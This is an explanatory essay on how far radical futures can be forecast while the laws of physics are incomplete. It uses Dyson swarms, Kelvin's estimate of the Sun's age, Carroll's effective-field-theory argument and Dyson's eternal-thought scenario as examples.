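# How far radical futures can be forecast when the laws of physics are not fully known

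## What is being forecast, and what would a forecaster need to know?

Long-range forecasting means trying to work out what will or could happen well beyond the period people ordinarily plan for. There is no agreed minimum range, but the EA Forum's *Long-range forecasting*, a reference entry on a discussion site for effective altruists, uses a threshold of ten years, following Luke Muehlhauser's 2019 study for Open Philanthropy, *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*. That definition covers both a government's pension projection and a claim about who will control the Andromeda galaxy in a billion years.

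Claims like the Andromeda one are about radical futures, meaning futures whose technology or way of life differs from ours more than ours differs from the Stone Age's. Physicists and philosophers have asked how much computing a civilisation could do in such a future, how fast it could spread between stars, and whether two such civilisations would fight. The laws of physics are not fully known, and such civilisations do not exist yet, or at least nobody has found one.

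### Four kinds of claim

Much of the disagreement about radical futures comes from grouping together claims that need quite different support. One example is enough to show the difference. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested, in *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation*, that astronomers look for civilisations that had surrounded their stars with habitats and machinery for catching starlight. The idea became famous as the "Dyson sphere", though Dyson meant a "loose collection or swarm of objects" (quoted in SETI Institute, 2018), each on its own orbit, rather than a solid ball.

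A **limit claim** is a claim that no technology, however advanced, can exceed some bound. One limit claim about the swarm is that no set of collectors around the Sun can gather more than about 4 × 10²⁶ watts of sunlight, because the Sun gives out no more than that. The bound applies only to the collectors. A civilisation that lifted hydrogen out of the Sun and fused it faster than the Sun does could have more power.

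Claims about physical limits can stay accurate for longer than forecasts about engineering. *Solar power, from futurist speculation to business plan* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026) describes a 1931 article in which the inventor Nikola Tesla put the strength of direct sunlight at nearly 7,300 horsepower per acre. That is about 1.35 kilowatts per square metre, within a percent or so of the modern figure for sunlight at the Earth's distance from the Sun. Tesla had mainly steam turbines in mind, which he expected to deliver about 200 horsepower per acre, and he thought the cost of storing the energy was the great obstacle. Solar farms now use batteries and photovoltaic cells, which Tesla had mentioned as a prospect.

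A **possibility claim** is a claim that someone could build a certain technology, leaving open whether or when anyone will. Dyson argued for the swarm by comparing the energy and material it would need with what the solar system could supply. Taking Jupiter apart would use about 10³⁷ joules, which is what the Sun radiates in 800 years. Spread over a sphere at twice the Earth's distance from the Sun, Jupiter's mass would come to 200 grams per square centimetre. That would make a layer two or three metres thick, which Dyson thought was enough to live in and to hold the machinery. He gave these figures, without a design, as evidence that the project is "not absurd", and they can't show much more than that.

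The details of the design matter here. Annotators of Dyson's paper on Fermat's Library calculated that a rigid, motionless shell at the Earth's distance from the Sun would be under a stress of roughly 2.4 × 10¹² newtons per square metre. Perfectly aligned chemical bonds could bear about 10¹¹. The solid shell of science fiction would therefore break if it were built from known materials, but separate objects in orbit would not face this stress.

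A **conditional forecast** is a claim that something will happen if stated conditions hold. If a civilisation surrounds a star like the Sun with collectors at twice the Earth's distance, the swarm will glow in the infrared. The reasoning is short. Energy that comes in must eventually go out again as heat, so the swarm warms up until it radiates as much power as it absorbs. For a swarm that radiates like an ideal black surface, the temperature *T* follows from the star's power *L* and the swarm's radius *R*:

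*T* = (*L* / 4π*R*²σ)^¼

Here σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, which relates a surface's temperature to the heat it gives off. For the Sun's power, the temperature is about 277 kelvin, close to the freezing point of water, and an object at that temperature radiates most strongly at a wavelength of about 10 micrometres. Dyson's proposed search is based on this calculation, which does not depend on the builders' motives.

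In other conditional forecasts, nearly all the uncertainty is in the condition. Dyson noted that industry growing at 1 percent a year would expand by a factor of 10¹² in some 3,000 years. The arithmetic is correct, but at 2 percent the same expansion takes about 1,400 years, and if growth stops it never happens.

An **unconditional forecast** is a claim that something will happen, without conditions. "Our descendants will build a swarm" is one, and so is "there is a 70 percent chance that they will build it by the year 5000", since a date or a probability does not add a condition. Dyson came close to making such a forecast for other species. He expected any intelligent species, "barring accidents", to occupy such a structure within a few thousand years of industrialising, because he assumed that populations grow until they press on their resources. He declined to make the same forecast for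 humanity, writing, "I do not argue that this is what will happen in our system".

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's Technological Completion Conjecture, set out in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), would let a forecaster infer what people will be able to do from what technology could do. It says that if scientific and technological effort does not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Bostrom notes that this might be false, because some possible technology might be too hard to develop with any amount of effort, or people might never develop it even though research continues. He also stresses that even if the conjecture is true, people with the means to build a swarm might not build one.

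### Four kinds of ignorance

An astronomer who forecasts a solar eclipse a century ahead needs the law of gravity and the masses, current positions and velocities of the Sun, Earth and Moon. She can calculate the eclipse from these. She is less certain which towns will lie under the shadow, and the uncertainty grows over the centuries, because she lacks exact figures for small irregularities in the Earth's rotation. She doesn't need to know what telescopes will look like by then or who will be in government. She does assume that nobody will move the Moon, but she doesn't need to state this because people have no means of doing so.

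A forecaster of civilisations cannot leave it unsaid, and may be ignorant in four ways.

A forecaster would need to know the laws of physics, but some may be undiscovered and others may be wrong in conditions that nobody has tested. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* that a war between two galaxy-spanning civilisations would favour the defender. He assumes that wormholes, time travel and faster-than-light travel are impossible, and admits that if any of them is possible "all bets are off". The philosopher Karl Popper held that nobody can scientifically predict what people will only learn later. If he was right, this kind of ignorance is permanent.

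A forecaster can know the right laws and still lack the constants and initial conditions to put into them. Anders Sandberg, a researcher who has spent years on a book about the physical limits of civilisation, gave an example in an interview with Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. A probe moving near the speed of light would suffer something like a small nuclear explosion whenever it struck a dust grain. Astronomers can see fine dust between the stars, but the larger grains are hard to observe and nobody knows how many there are. The speed at which a civilisation could spread depends partly on that number.

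A forecaster also needs to know whether the engineering is feasible, because physical law may permit a machine that nobody ever gets to work or that is ruinously expensive. Sandberg is not very worried about this for the swarm, because he thinks self-replicating robots about as intelligent as animals could mine asteroids and assemble the collectors. This is an expert's judgement about machines that do not exist, so it deserves less confidence than the temperature calculation above.

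Nobody knows what future people will want, so Sandberg prefers to ask what physics would let them do, an approach he shares with the physicist Max Tegmark. In one future he sketches, people copy their minds into software and live on computers powered by solar panels covering part of the Sahara. These people might be able to build a swarm but have no use for one. Sandberg finds this future slightly unlikely, since somebody would eventually want to go and look at space.

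People's choices can make a forecast fail even when everything else is known. Wiblin, in a 2026 talk on Millidge's essay, describes a gunner in Andromeda aiming a laser at the Milky Way, 2.5 million light years away. The gunner sees each target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. Stars drift predictably enough over those five million years for the gunner to hit them, but a habitat that changes course at random could be anywhere in an enormous volume of space. Stars also become hard to predict once somebody can move them. Sandberg describes how, over something like 10²⁰ years, chance encounters between stars will fling some out of our galaxy and drop others into its central black hole. He adds the condition that nobody intervenes, which an eclipse forecaster never has to state.

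The kinds of ignorance bear on the kinds of claim very unevenly.

| Kind of claim | Applied to the swarm | What the forecaster has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | Collectors cannot gather more than about 4 × 10²⁶ watts of sunlight | The laws; the Sun's output |
| Possibility | A civilisation could build one | The laws; the matter and energy to hand; the engineering |
| Conditional | If one surrounds the Sun at twice the Earth's distance, it will glow near 10 micrometres | The laws; the Sun's output (the condition takes the engineering and the choice as given) |
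| Unconditional | Our descendants will build one | All of the above, and what our descendants will choose |

### Kardashev types and technological maturity

Writers on radical futures usually rank civilisations by power consumption, on a scale that the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev published in 1964. In Kardashev's definitions, which Ćirković (2016) reproduces, a Type I civilisation is near Earth's level at the time, about 4 × 10¹² watts. A Type II civilisation is "capable of harnessing the energy radiated by its own star", about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, and Kardashev's example is a Dyson sphere. A Type III civilisation commands the energy of a galaxy, about 4 × 10³⁷ watts.

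Later writers, starting with the astronomer Carl Sagan, rounded the levels to 10¹⁶, 10²⁶ and 10³⁶ watts, which moved Type I well above anything humanity has reached. The rounded levels allow decimal grades, using the formula *K* = (log₁₀ *P* − 6) / 10, where *P* is power in watts. Humanity used about 1.7 × 10¹³ watts in 2015, for a grade of 0.72.

The scale has recently appeared in regulatory documents. In January 2026 the rocket company SpaceX asked the US communications regulator, the FCC, for permission to launch up to a million satellites as orbital data centres. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) quotes the company's description of the system as a "first step" towards a Type II civilisation. *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026) reports that the regulator approved the application on 25 November,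 on condition that one satellite is in orbit by 2033 and all of them by 2040. The step would be small, because for a million satellites to take in the Sun's whole output, each would have to handle more than twenty million times the power that all of humanity used in 2015. A forecast that SpaceX will meet the 2040 deadline is an ordinary long-range forecast that can be scored, but meeting the deadline would provide very little evidence about the radical future of a Type II civilisation.

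A civilisation's Kardashev type measures only how much power it uses. Technological maturity is a hypothetical state in which a civilisation has nearly every capability that physical law allows. Wiblin describes it as having "maxed out" the technology tree, with nothing useful left to invent. The two often appear together in this literature, as in Millidge's warring galaxies, which are both mature and Type III. But Sandberg's software people in the Sahara could be mature and still score below 1 on the Kardashev scale.

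Maturity is attractive to a forecaster because it removes the need to guess the order in which inventions arrive. The argument is that every route leads to the same end state, which physics describes. Bostrom makes a similar point about time in general, using the example of a traveller. It may be impossible to say where she will be an hour into her journey, yet quite predictable that she will have arrived after five hours. The comparison works only if there is a destination and she keeps going. For technology, this means that something like the Completion Conjecture must be true.

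### Credence and expected value

People who write about radical futures usually offer credences rather than claim certainty. Credences are degrees of belief expressed as probabilities, so a credence of 0.01 in a claim means giving it a one-in-a-hundred chance of being true. To turn credences into decisions, these writers multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results to get an expected value.

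Suppose an infrared search for swarms costs 1 unit and a discovery would be worth 10,000 (the numbers are invented). With a credence of one in a thousand that the search succeeds, the expected gain is 10 units, well above the cost, but with a credence of one in a hundred thousand it is only 0.1 units, and the search would waste money. Two astronomers could therefore agree that success is "very unlikely" and still disagree about whether to look, so it matters whether anyone can estimate the credence to within a factor of a hundred. Dyson thought nobody could estimate one relevant probability, that of the circumstances in which a swarm would leave a star visible inside it or beside it. He wrote that "it is impossible to guess the probability", but still recommended beginning the search with visible stars.

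### The sceptical thesis in two strengths

The strong form of the sceptical thesis is that nothing useful can be said about radical futures. The closest view in Bostrom's paper is one he attributes to Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz, who wrote about the social effects of nanotechnology. They called predictability "irrelevant" to preparing for the future, and recommended knowledge, attention to the present, a capacity to learn and resilient institutions. Bostrom replies that each of these relies on prediction. Learning from experience, for instance, is useful only if the lessons will still apply.

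The reply correctly shows that planners need to make some predictions. But those predictions cover years or decades, and someone could accept all of them and still think that claims about the year one million are worthless.

Bostrom's other argument is more relevant. He writes that predictability is "a matter of degree", and that anyone who can rule out even one scenario has some of it. A single sound limit claim would then show that something can be said about the future. The strong sceptic would have to rely on the word "useful" and argue that what can be said is too little to guide anybody.

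The weak form of the thesis is that only some kinds of claim about radical futures can be supported. A weak sceptic might accept the bound on sunlight and the infrared glow but reject any forecast that our descendants will build the swarm. This position would be wrong if unknown physics undermined even the claims about physical limits, or if forecasters had a method and a record good enough to also support unconditional forecasts. The following sections test both forms.

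## Which conclusions survive the discovery of new physics?

The weak sceptic accepts the bound on sunlight and the infrared glow of a swarm, because both follow from known physics. But physicists have revised known physics before. In 1850 they thought Newton's laws of motion and gravity were exact, which they are not. It's fair to ask how reliable a claim about the year one million can be if it rests on laws that physicists may replace by 2100.

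### Why old laws keep working

Newton's laws still work for nearly everything they worked for in 1850. Take the energy of a moving body, which Newtonian mechanics puts at ½*mv*². Einstein's special relativity replaced that formula with a more complicated one. For speeds *v* well below the speed of light *c*, the new formula comes to

*E* ≈ ½*mv*² (1 + ¾ *v*²/*c*² + …)

The Earth orbits the Sun at 30 kilometres per second, a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, so Newton's formula for its kinetic energy is off by less than one part in a hundred million. For a starship at half the speed of light, the formula gives about four-fifths of the correct value, and at 99 percent of the speed of light it gives about a twelfth.

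Any replacement for Newton's laws had to agree with them at low speeds, because astronomers and engineers had already checked them there against planets, pendulums and cannonballs. A new theory can differ from a well-tested old one only where nobody has looked, or by less than anybody could measure. A theory's **tested regime** is the range of energies, distances and times over which people have checked it by experiment or observation. The old predictions survive as approximations inside that range but may fail badly outside it. Discover's *The Effective Field Theory of Everyday Life Revisited* points out that a physicist needs general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, to discuss black holes, and would need a quantum theory of gravity to discuss the birth of the universe.

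None of this shows that the list of laws and ingredients is complete. In the early nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the path astronomers had calculated. Newton's law was accurate enough, but the astronomers had left out Neptune, which nobody had found yet. Anyone who forecasts with a law has to list the things it acts on, and usually has to assume that no other law matters. The **completeness assumption** is that no undiscovered law, substance or process affects the result.

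### How long can the Sun shine?

William Thomson (Lord Kelvin) made the completeness assumption about the Sun. He knew roughly how much heat the Sun gives off, and he calculated that the most energetic chemical reaction he knew of could sustain it for only about 3,000 years, even if the reaction consumed the Sun's whole mass. He therefore ruled out burning as the source of the Sun's energy.

Gravity could supply much more energy. Thomson adopted a theory from the German physicist Hermann von Helmholtz in which the Sun formed from pieces of matter that fell together and heated up as they collided. In this theory, the Sun has been cooling and shrinking ever since, releasing more energy as its matter falls further inwards. The total energy released by a ball of mass *M* and radius *R* is about *GM*²/*R*, where *G* is Newton's gravitational constant. For the Sun, this is 3.8 × 10⁴¹ joules, enough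 to sustain its output of 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts for 10¹⁵ seconds, or about 30 million years. The exact figure depends on how the mass is spread out. A ball of uniform density releases three-fifths as much, enough for 19 million years, which is close to Helmholtz's own estimate of 20 million.

In his 1887 public lecture *The Sun's Heat, Part 1*, Thomson explained the mechanism with an imaginary machine. Somebody digs a pit that is one metre square at the Sun's surface and tapers to a point at the Sun's centre. The excavated matter becomes a weight that drives a paddle in a vat of fluid at the top of the pit. The top of the weight needs to sink only 35 metres a year to make the fluid as hot and bright as a square metre of the Sun. At that rate the Sun's radius would shrink by one ten-thousandth in 2,000 years, far too little for old astronomical records to reveal.

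*Popular Lectures and Addresses* reprints Thomson's 1862 conclusion that the Sun had most probably not lit the Earth for 100 million years, and almost certainly not for 500 million. He also concluded that it would not sustain the Earth's inhabitants for many million years more, "unless sources now unknown to us are prepared in the great storehouse of creation". By 1887 he had narrowed the figures. He thought it "exceedingly rash" to assume more than 20 million years of past sunlight, or to count on more than five or six million years to come.

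The Sun is about 4.6 billion years old. It runs on nuclear fusion, which turns hydrogen into helium and converts about 0.7 percent of the hydrogen's mass into energy. Only the core is hot enough for fusion, so we can assume that a tenth of the Sun's hydrogen fuses. If the Sun were all hydrogen, this would release 0.1 × 0.007 × *Mc*², or 1.3 × 10⁴⁴ joules, enough for about 10 billion years. Allowing for the helium that the Sun started with reduces this to about seven billion.

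Thomson underestimated the Sun's age by a factor of several hundred because he left out fusion. Errors in his data mattered far less. By 1887 he had replaced his original measurement of sunlight, 78,000 horsepower per square metre of the Sun's surface, with a less accurate one, 133,000. The modern value is about 84,000. The change cut Helmholtz's estimate of 20 million years to 12 million.

The laws Thomson used were sound too. Energy is conserved, and a shrinking ball of gas does release heat, which is how young stars shine before fusion starts. His result is still correct as a conditional forecast that a star like the Sun lasts for tens of millions of years if contraction is its only large source of heat. His mistake was to assume that the Sun had no other large source.

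Thomson deserves credit for his caveat, but he applied it only to the future. He was nearly certain about the past, although an unknown source of heat would upset both estimates. Geological evidence also suggested that something was missing. Darwin had estimated that the erosion of the Weald, in southern England, took 300 million years, and in 1862 Thomson treated the conflict with his own estimate as a reason to doubt the geology. Darwin's figure was rough, and he dropped it from later editions of *On the Origin of Species*, but the geologists were right that the Earth was very old. The discovery of radioactivity in 1896 finally put the physicists' figures in question, as AIP's *Kelvin, Wenner and the Ages of the Sun and the Earth* recounts for the age of the Earth.

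Thomson's claim that contraction could have powered the Sun for at least ten million years or so survived the discovery of another energy source. A minimum like this holds unless an undiscovered process gets in the way, but a maximum reached by adding up the known sources fails as soon as somebody finds another large one. The limit on the sunlight a swarm can collect doesn't have this weakness, because astronomers measure the Sun's whole output directly, whatever produces it.

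People still mix the two kinds of support. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that an AI far cleverer than humans "very likely won't overturn laws already known", and that it would have to obey the conservation of energy and get its energy from the Sun, the Earth or the Moon. The conservation law is about as secure as anything in physics, but the list is an inventory of known sources, like Thomson's.

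### What past failures predict

Some philosophers think the history of science gives a general reason to distrust current theories. In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, Laudan (1981) attacked the idea that a theory's success is good evidence that it is approximately true. He listed successful theories built around things that do not exist, such as caloric, a fluid thought to be heat, and the ether, a substance thought to carry light waves. He guessed that for every highly successful past theory whose central terms refer to something real, there were half a dozen whose terms do not.

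Laudan is commonly read as arguing by induction that because most successful theories of the past were false, today's probably are too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* objects that nobody knows where the six-to-one ratio comes from or how to count theories. The induction also leaves out the evidence for current theories, which is far better than the evidence for caloric ever was. On another reading, Laudan needs no ratio because he is only challenging the inference from success to truth, and a few clear counterexamples would be enough to put that inference in doubt.

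A forecaster can accept much of Laudan's argument, since a forecast needs correct predictions more than a correct account of what exists. In the 1820s Augustin Fresnel, who thought of light as a wave in the ether, derived formulas for how much light a glass surface reflects. Physicists later gave up the ether, but the same formulas follow from James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism. The mathematician Henri Poincaré used this case to argue that a theory's equations survive after physicists abandon its account of what exists.

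One of Laudan's own examples supports the same conclusion. Nineteenth-century chemists wrongly assumed that matter is neither created nor destroyed. But breaking the bond between two carbon atoms takes 3.6 electronvolts (a unit of energy suited to single particles), which changes their combined mass by less than two parts in ten billion, too little for any chemist's balance to have detected. Laudan doubted that later theories generally contain earlier ones as special cases. He had a point about explanations, but a new theory must still reproduce the results already measured.

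Thomson's estimate is a poor fit for Laudan's induction. Physicists did replace the law of gravity he used, but at the Sun's surface general relativity corrects that law by about two parts in a million, which would change a lifetime of 30 million years by something like 60 years. The contraction theory of sunlight could instead count as one of Laudan's successful but false theories. But it clashed with geology, so it is hard to say whether it was ever successful, and the problem of counting arises again.

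The philosopher Kyle Stanford's argument from unconceived alternatives, which he published as a book in 2006, fits much better. Scientists often settle on a theory by ruling out all the rivals they can think of, which works only if the true theory is among those they considered. Stanford argued that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that their evidence supported equally well and that later scientists accepted. He saw no reason to expect today's scientists to do better.

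Thomson reasoned this way in 1862. His first reason for believing that falling matter had heated the Sun was that "No other natural explanation, except by chemical action, can be conceived". He then ruled out chemical action. He could hardly have considered fusion, because nobody knew that atoms have nuclei until half a century later.

Stanford's argument is less helpful for identifying which conclusions are at risk. We can now see that Thomson's treatment of gravity was sound and his inventory of energy sources was not, but Stanford objects that defenders of science use hindsight to choose the "good" parts of old theories. The philosopher Stathis Psillos replies that one can identify the parts that produced a theory's successes without knowing what replaced it. Psillos seems to be right in Thomson's case, because a careful reader in 1887 could have noticed that many experiments supported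 the conservation of energy, while the only reason to rule out other energy sources was that nobody had thought of one.

### Carroll's case for a complete list

The physicist Sean Carroll thinks physicists can now rule out rival theories together rather than one at a time. In *The Laws Underlying The Physics of Everyday Life Are Completely Understood* (2010), he claimed that any undiscovered particle or force must be too heavy, too short-lived, too weak or too short-ranged to affect what people see around them. He did not claim that physicists understand brains or the weather. In a later post, he compared knowing the laws to knowing the rules of chess, which does not make anyone a grandmaster.

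Carroll (2021) made the full argument in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*. It concerns the "Core Theory", which combines the standard theory of particles and their forces with general relativity for weak gravity. Physicists treat the Core Theory as an effective field theory, which applies only below a stated energy per particle, called the cutoff (Λ). Physics above the cutoff, even if space itself has an unfamiliar structure, can affect events below it only by changing the values of known quantities or adding terms to the equations.

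Those added terms must have the right units, so each is divided by Λ or a power of Λ. At an energy *E* well below the cutoff, their relative effect is therefore about *E*/Λ or smaller, as long as the numbers multiplying them are not enormous. Carroll acknowledges that this condition is expected but not proven. He puts the cutoff at about 10¹¹ electronvolts, the highest energy per particle that colliders have explored. Chemical reactions involve a few electronvolts, so the added terms should change them by less than one part in ten billion. Fusing two heavy forms of hydrogen releases about 2 × 10⁷ electronvolts, also far below the cutoff.

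That leaves new particles with lower energies. Carroll relies on crossing symmetry, a feature of quantum field theory which implies that if an unknown particle can push on an electron, smashing an electron into its antiparticle can create that particle. Experiments at a collider at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, found that such collisions produced 2.984 ± 0.008 kinds of neutrino-like particle, consistent with the three kinds of neutrino already known. Carroll concludes that no unknown particle lighter than about 4 × 10¹⁰ electronvolts interacts with ordinary matter as strongly as neutrinos do. Neutrinos interact so rarely that, of the roughly 10²¹ that pass through a person in a lifetime, about one hits anything. Experiments also show that any new force with a range above a tenth of a millimetre must be weaker than gravity.

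An obvious objection is that people have always thought they understood the physics of everyday life. Computational Complexity's *Physics of Everday Life* (2019), a post on a theoretical computer science blog, suggests that the ancient Greeks and the physicists after Newton would have made the same claim. But Carroll's follow-up post, *The Laws Underlying The Physics of Everyday Life Really Are Completely Understood*, says that a century ago it was easy to name everyday things that physics could not explain, such as why the Sun shines.

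This is easy to say in hindsight, but in 1887 Thomson called the basic account of why the Sun shines "an established result of scientific inquiry". Carroll's later paper gives a better answer by pointing out that older theories did not indicate where they would fail. Newton's law of gravity could have broken down for strong gravity, weak gravity, high speeds or antimatter, and only experiments could show which. An effective field theory specifies the range of conditions in which it should hold.

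Thomson compared the Sun's surface with the furnace of a locomotive, where particles have a fraction of an electronvolt of energy each. Particles at the Sun's centre have over a thousand electronvolts each. Nobody had tested Thomson's physics under those conditions, and he had no way of telling that this mattered. Those conditions are now well within the range that experiments have tested.

In 1929 the physicist Paul Dirac wrote that the laws needed for "the whole of chemistry" were completely known. Physicists have since discovered the neutron, quarks and the Higgs boson, and chemistry has needed no new fundamental laws. Wilczek (2015), in *Physics in 100 Years*, judges that Dirac's claim "looks better than ever", and expects that physicists will supplement the Core Theory but that "its core will persist". Dirac's claim covered a limited set of phenomena, and one success does not establish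 a rule, but that success is evidence that such a claim can hold through decades of new physics.

Carroll's argument is also open to question because it assumes quantum mechanics, relativity and locality. Locality here means that a large object's influence is the sum of what its particles do. As an example of how it could fail, Carroll imagines a force that particles would produce when arranged as a human brain but not when arranged as a cantaloupe. He says that, as far as he knows, nobody has investigated this possibility carefully, though he sees little reason to. Adlam (2024), in *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Reductionism*, questions the more general idea that large-scale facts always depend on small-scale ones. If Adlam's alternative is right, we might not be able to infer how large objects behave from collisions between single particles.

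Carroll has also written that minds acting on matter from outside physics would "overthrow everything we think we have learned about modern physics". *General Relativity, Mental Causation, and Energy Conservation* (2019) treats this as an exaggeration, and gives as a counterexample a standard theorem about how to quantise different kinds of field. Even if such minds are very unlikely, the广 point matters for forecasting, because new physics can invalidate a forecast without overturning established laws. The discovery of fusion invalidated Thomson's forecast but left gravity and the conservation of energy intact.

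### Why nobody can observe completeness

Tavakol and Anderson (2015), in *We have time because we shall never know*, argue that nobody can ever verify the assumption that the current laws of physics are complete, which they call "closure". They are criticizing arguments that time does not exist, many of which rely on closure. Others rely on "partial closure", the assumption that some feature of today's laws will appear in every later theory, including a final one.

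Two of Tavakol and Anderson's reasons for doubt concern the laws themselves. First, scientific theories have to remain open to future tests, and no test could show that there is nothing left to find. An unknown process could always lie outside an experiment's range or have effects too small for it to detect. Second, the known laws may hold only as long as undiscovered ones make no difference, in which case long-term predictions would be less reliable. The other two reasons, chaos and ignorance of starting conditions, would limit forecasts even if the laws were complete. Tavakol and Anderson explicitly exempt approximate predictions, so they don't dispute that Newton's mechanics survives at low speeds.

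This is true of physics as a whole, but people can check the inventory for a particular calculation. If Victorian astronomers could have measured the Sun's radius precisely enough, they would have found that it was not shrinking by the 35 metres a year that Thomson's account required. Modern physicists can test whether fusion powers the Sun by counting the neutrinos it produces, which escape from the core. Detectors on Earth pick up about as many as they should if fusion supplies the Sun's measured power. Another large source of sunlight is therefore unlikely, though this check would not reveal a small one.

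Carroll says he is offering good reasons, not a proof, so his view and that of Tavakol and Anderson can both be right. But his case concerns everyday experience, and a process too slow to notice in a lifetime may be decisive over 10⁴⁰ years. Wilczek, for example, expects physicists to observe the decay of protons, the particles at the centre of every hydrogen atom. Experiments that watch enormous numbers of protons have found no decays, which puts the average lifetime above roughly 10³⁴ years. Decay this slow would not matter for building a bridge, but it would undermine the claim that a civilisation could store its records in solid matter forever.

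### Which gaps could matter to engineers?

Physicists already know of several things that the Core Theory leaves out, but Carroll doubts that filling these gaps will change technology. He says the last discovery in fundamental physics that engineers put to use was arguably the pion, a particle found in 1947. He predicts that the particles left to find will either need vast accelerators to produce and decay almost at once, or pass through matter so easily that nobody can do much with them. He makes this prediction for the "foreseeable future", so it does not extend to a million years from now.

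Many proposals for radical futures involve only conditions under which known physics has been tested. Dyson's swarm uses ordinary matter and sunlight. A probe traveling at 99 percent of the speed of light would collide with stray hydrogen nuclei at about 6 × 10⁹ electronvolts, an energy that colliders routinely reach.

**Dark energy**, whatever is speeding up the expansion of the universe, is the least promising gap in known physics for an engineer. A cubic kilometre of space contains about half a joule of it. If it is spread perfectly evenly and never changes, there is no difference in level to exploit, unlike with water behind a dam. It matters to a civilisation mainly because it determines which galaxies anyone can reach, so measurements of whether it changes affect forecasts of that reach.

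**Quantum gravity** should become important at around 10²⁸ electronvolts per particle, 10¹⁷ times the energy that colliders have explored. A complete theory would not affect ordinary machines, but it could matter a great deal for proposals that use black holes or wormholes, or that pack as much information as possible into a given space. Carroll's argument does not cover these proposals because it applies only where gravity is weak.

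A gap in quantum mechanics could affect engineering much sooner. Physicists disagree about what happens when a measurement turns several possible results into one actual result. If some undiscovered process does this to every sufficiently large system, it could limit the size of quantum computers. If quantum mechanics is exact, there is no such limit.

**Dark matter** is harder to place. Astronomers infer it from its gravity, and the universe holds about five times as much of it as ordinary matter. Near the Sun, a litre of space contains about 3 × 10¹¹ electronvolts of dark matter, counting its mass as energy. As the Sun moves through the galaxy, roughly ten watts' worth should stream through every square metre, less than a hundredth of the power of sunlight at the Earth's distance. Nobody can capture it, and it would be of little use on Earth if they could. But anyone who counted only the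 stars when estimating how much energy a whole galaxy can supply would be making Thomson's assumption.

The gap most like Thomson's may be the excess of matter over antimatter. The Big Bang should have produced equal amounts, and many physicists suspect that some process in the early universe changed the number of protons and neutrons minus the number of their antiparticles. If engineers could ever trigger such a process, they might turn nearly all of a proton's mass into energy, about 140 times what fusion yields. Nobody has seen it happen, and it may need temperatures that no machine can reach. Still, such a process could break an upper limit based on fusion, and even under known physics, matter falling into a black hole can release more energy per kilogram than fusion. A limit of *Mc*² for fuel of mass *M* would survive, because that is all the energy in the fuel, whatever process releases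 it.

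## How much do forecasts of the distant universe move when cosmology changes?

The stars will burn out, and the universe is getting colder. How long anyone could keep living and thinking depends on how the universe expands, and astronomers have revised their view of that more than once since the 1970s. Physicists have answered the question for three possible universes. In the first, life can last forever. In the second, it has to end, though perhaps not for 10⁵⁰ years. In the third, everything ends in about 20 billion years.

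Physical eschatology is the study of such questions. Ćirković's guide to the field's literature, *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*, treats the completeness assumption as central to the field.

### Thinking forever on a few hours of sunlight

Dyson (1979), in *Time without end*, argued that a society could think an unlimited number of thoughts on a limited store of energy. He assumed that consciousness depends on how a brain is organised, not on what it is made of, so people could move into bodies suited to the cold. He also assumed a scaling rule, under which a copy of a creature with all its internal energies reduced by some factor, in surroundings colder by the same factor, would have the same experiences at a proportionally slower speed. A copy at 150 kelvin would take two seconds to have a thought that takes a human one second at 300 kelvin.

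Thinking is also cheaper in the cold. Each thought produces a certain amount of entropy, or disorder, which the thinker has to get rid of as waste heat, and the energy this takes is proportional to the temperature. The copy at 150 kelvin spends half as much energy per thought and thinks half as fast, so it needs a quarter of the power. Dyson's formula for the power is

*m* = *kfQθ*²

Here *θ* is the creature's temperature, *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperatures into energies, and *f* sets the rate of thought to one moment of consciousness per second at 300 kelvin. *Q* is the entropy produced in each moment of consciousness, which Dyson put at 10²³ bits for one person and 10³³ bits for humanity.

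Gradual cooling is not enough to make life last forever. The power that a given amount of matter can radiate falls with the cube of its temperature, while the heat it has to lose falls only with the square, so a society that kept cooling would eventually overheat. Dyson proposed that people hibernate between periods of thought, while their radiators went on shedding heat.

In Dyson's example, the temperature and the fraction of time spent awake both fall in proportion to *t*^(−3/8), where *t* is the age of the universe. By the time the universe is 256 times its present age, people are awake for an eighth of the time, at 37 kelvin, and even then think at an eighth of our speed. Their average power is 1/512 of what it was at the start. Adding up thoughts and energy over all future time gives

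thoughts ∝ ∫ *t*^(−3/4) d*t*, which grows as *t*^(1/4) without limit

energy ∝ ∫ *t*^(−9/8) d*t*, which approaches a fixed total

Dyson's total for a society as complex as present humanity is about 6 × 10³⁰ joules, or a few hours of the Sun's output (he estimated eight).

Dyson stated his assumptions openly. He assumed that the laws of physics don't change, and he had evidence for that from Oklo in Gabon, where a natural nuclear reactor ran in a uranium deposit about two billion years ago. The isotopes it left behind imply that the strengths of nuclear and electrical forces have changed by no more than a few parts in 10¹⁸ per year. He also made the completeness assumption, and wrote that it was "in principle impossible" for him to support it with experiments. He treated protons as permanent for simplicity, but before the lectures were published he had to add a note about a "spate of papers"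 in which protons decay.

His forecast applied only to an "open" universe, one that expands forever. In a "closed" universe, which eventually collapses, he saw "no escape from frying". He expected observations to show before long which kind we live in.

### A universe that stops getting colder

In 1998 two teams of astronomers reported that distant exploding stars were fainter, and so farther away, than they would be if gravity were slowing the expansion of the universe. This showed that the expansion is speeding up. The simplest form of dark energy that would explain this is a cosmological constant, energy that fills space evenly and does not thin out as space expands.

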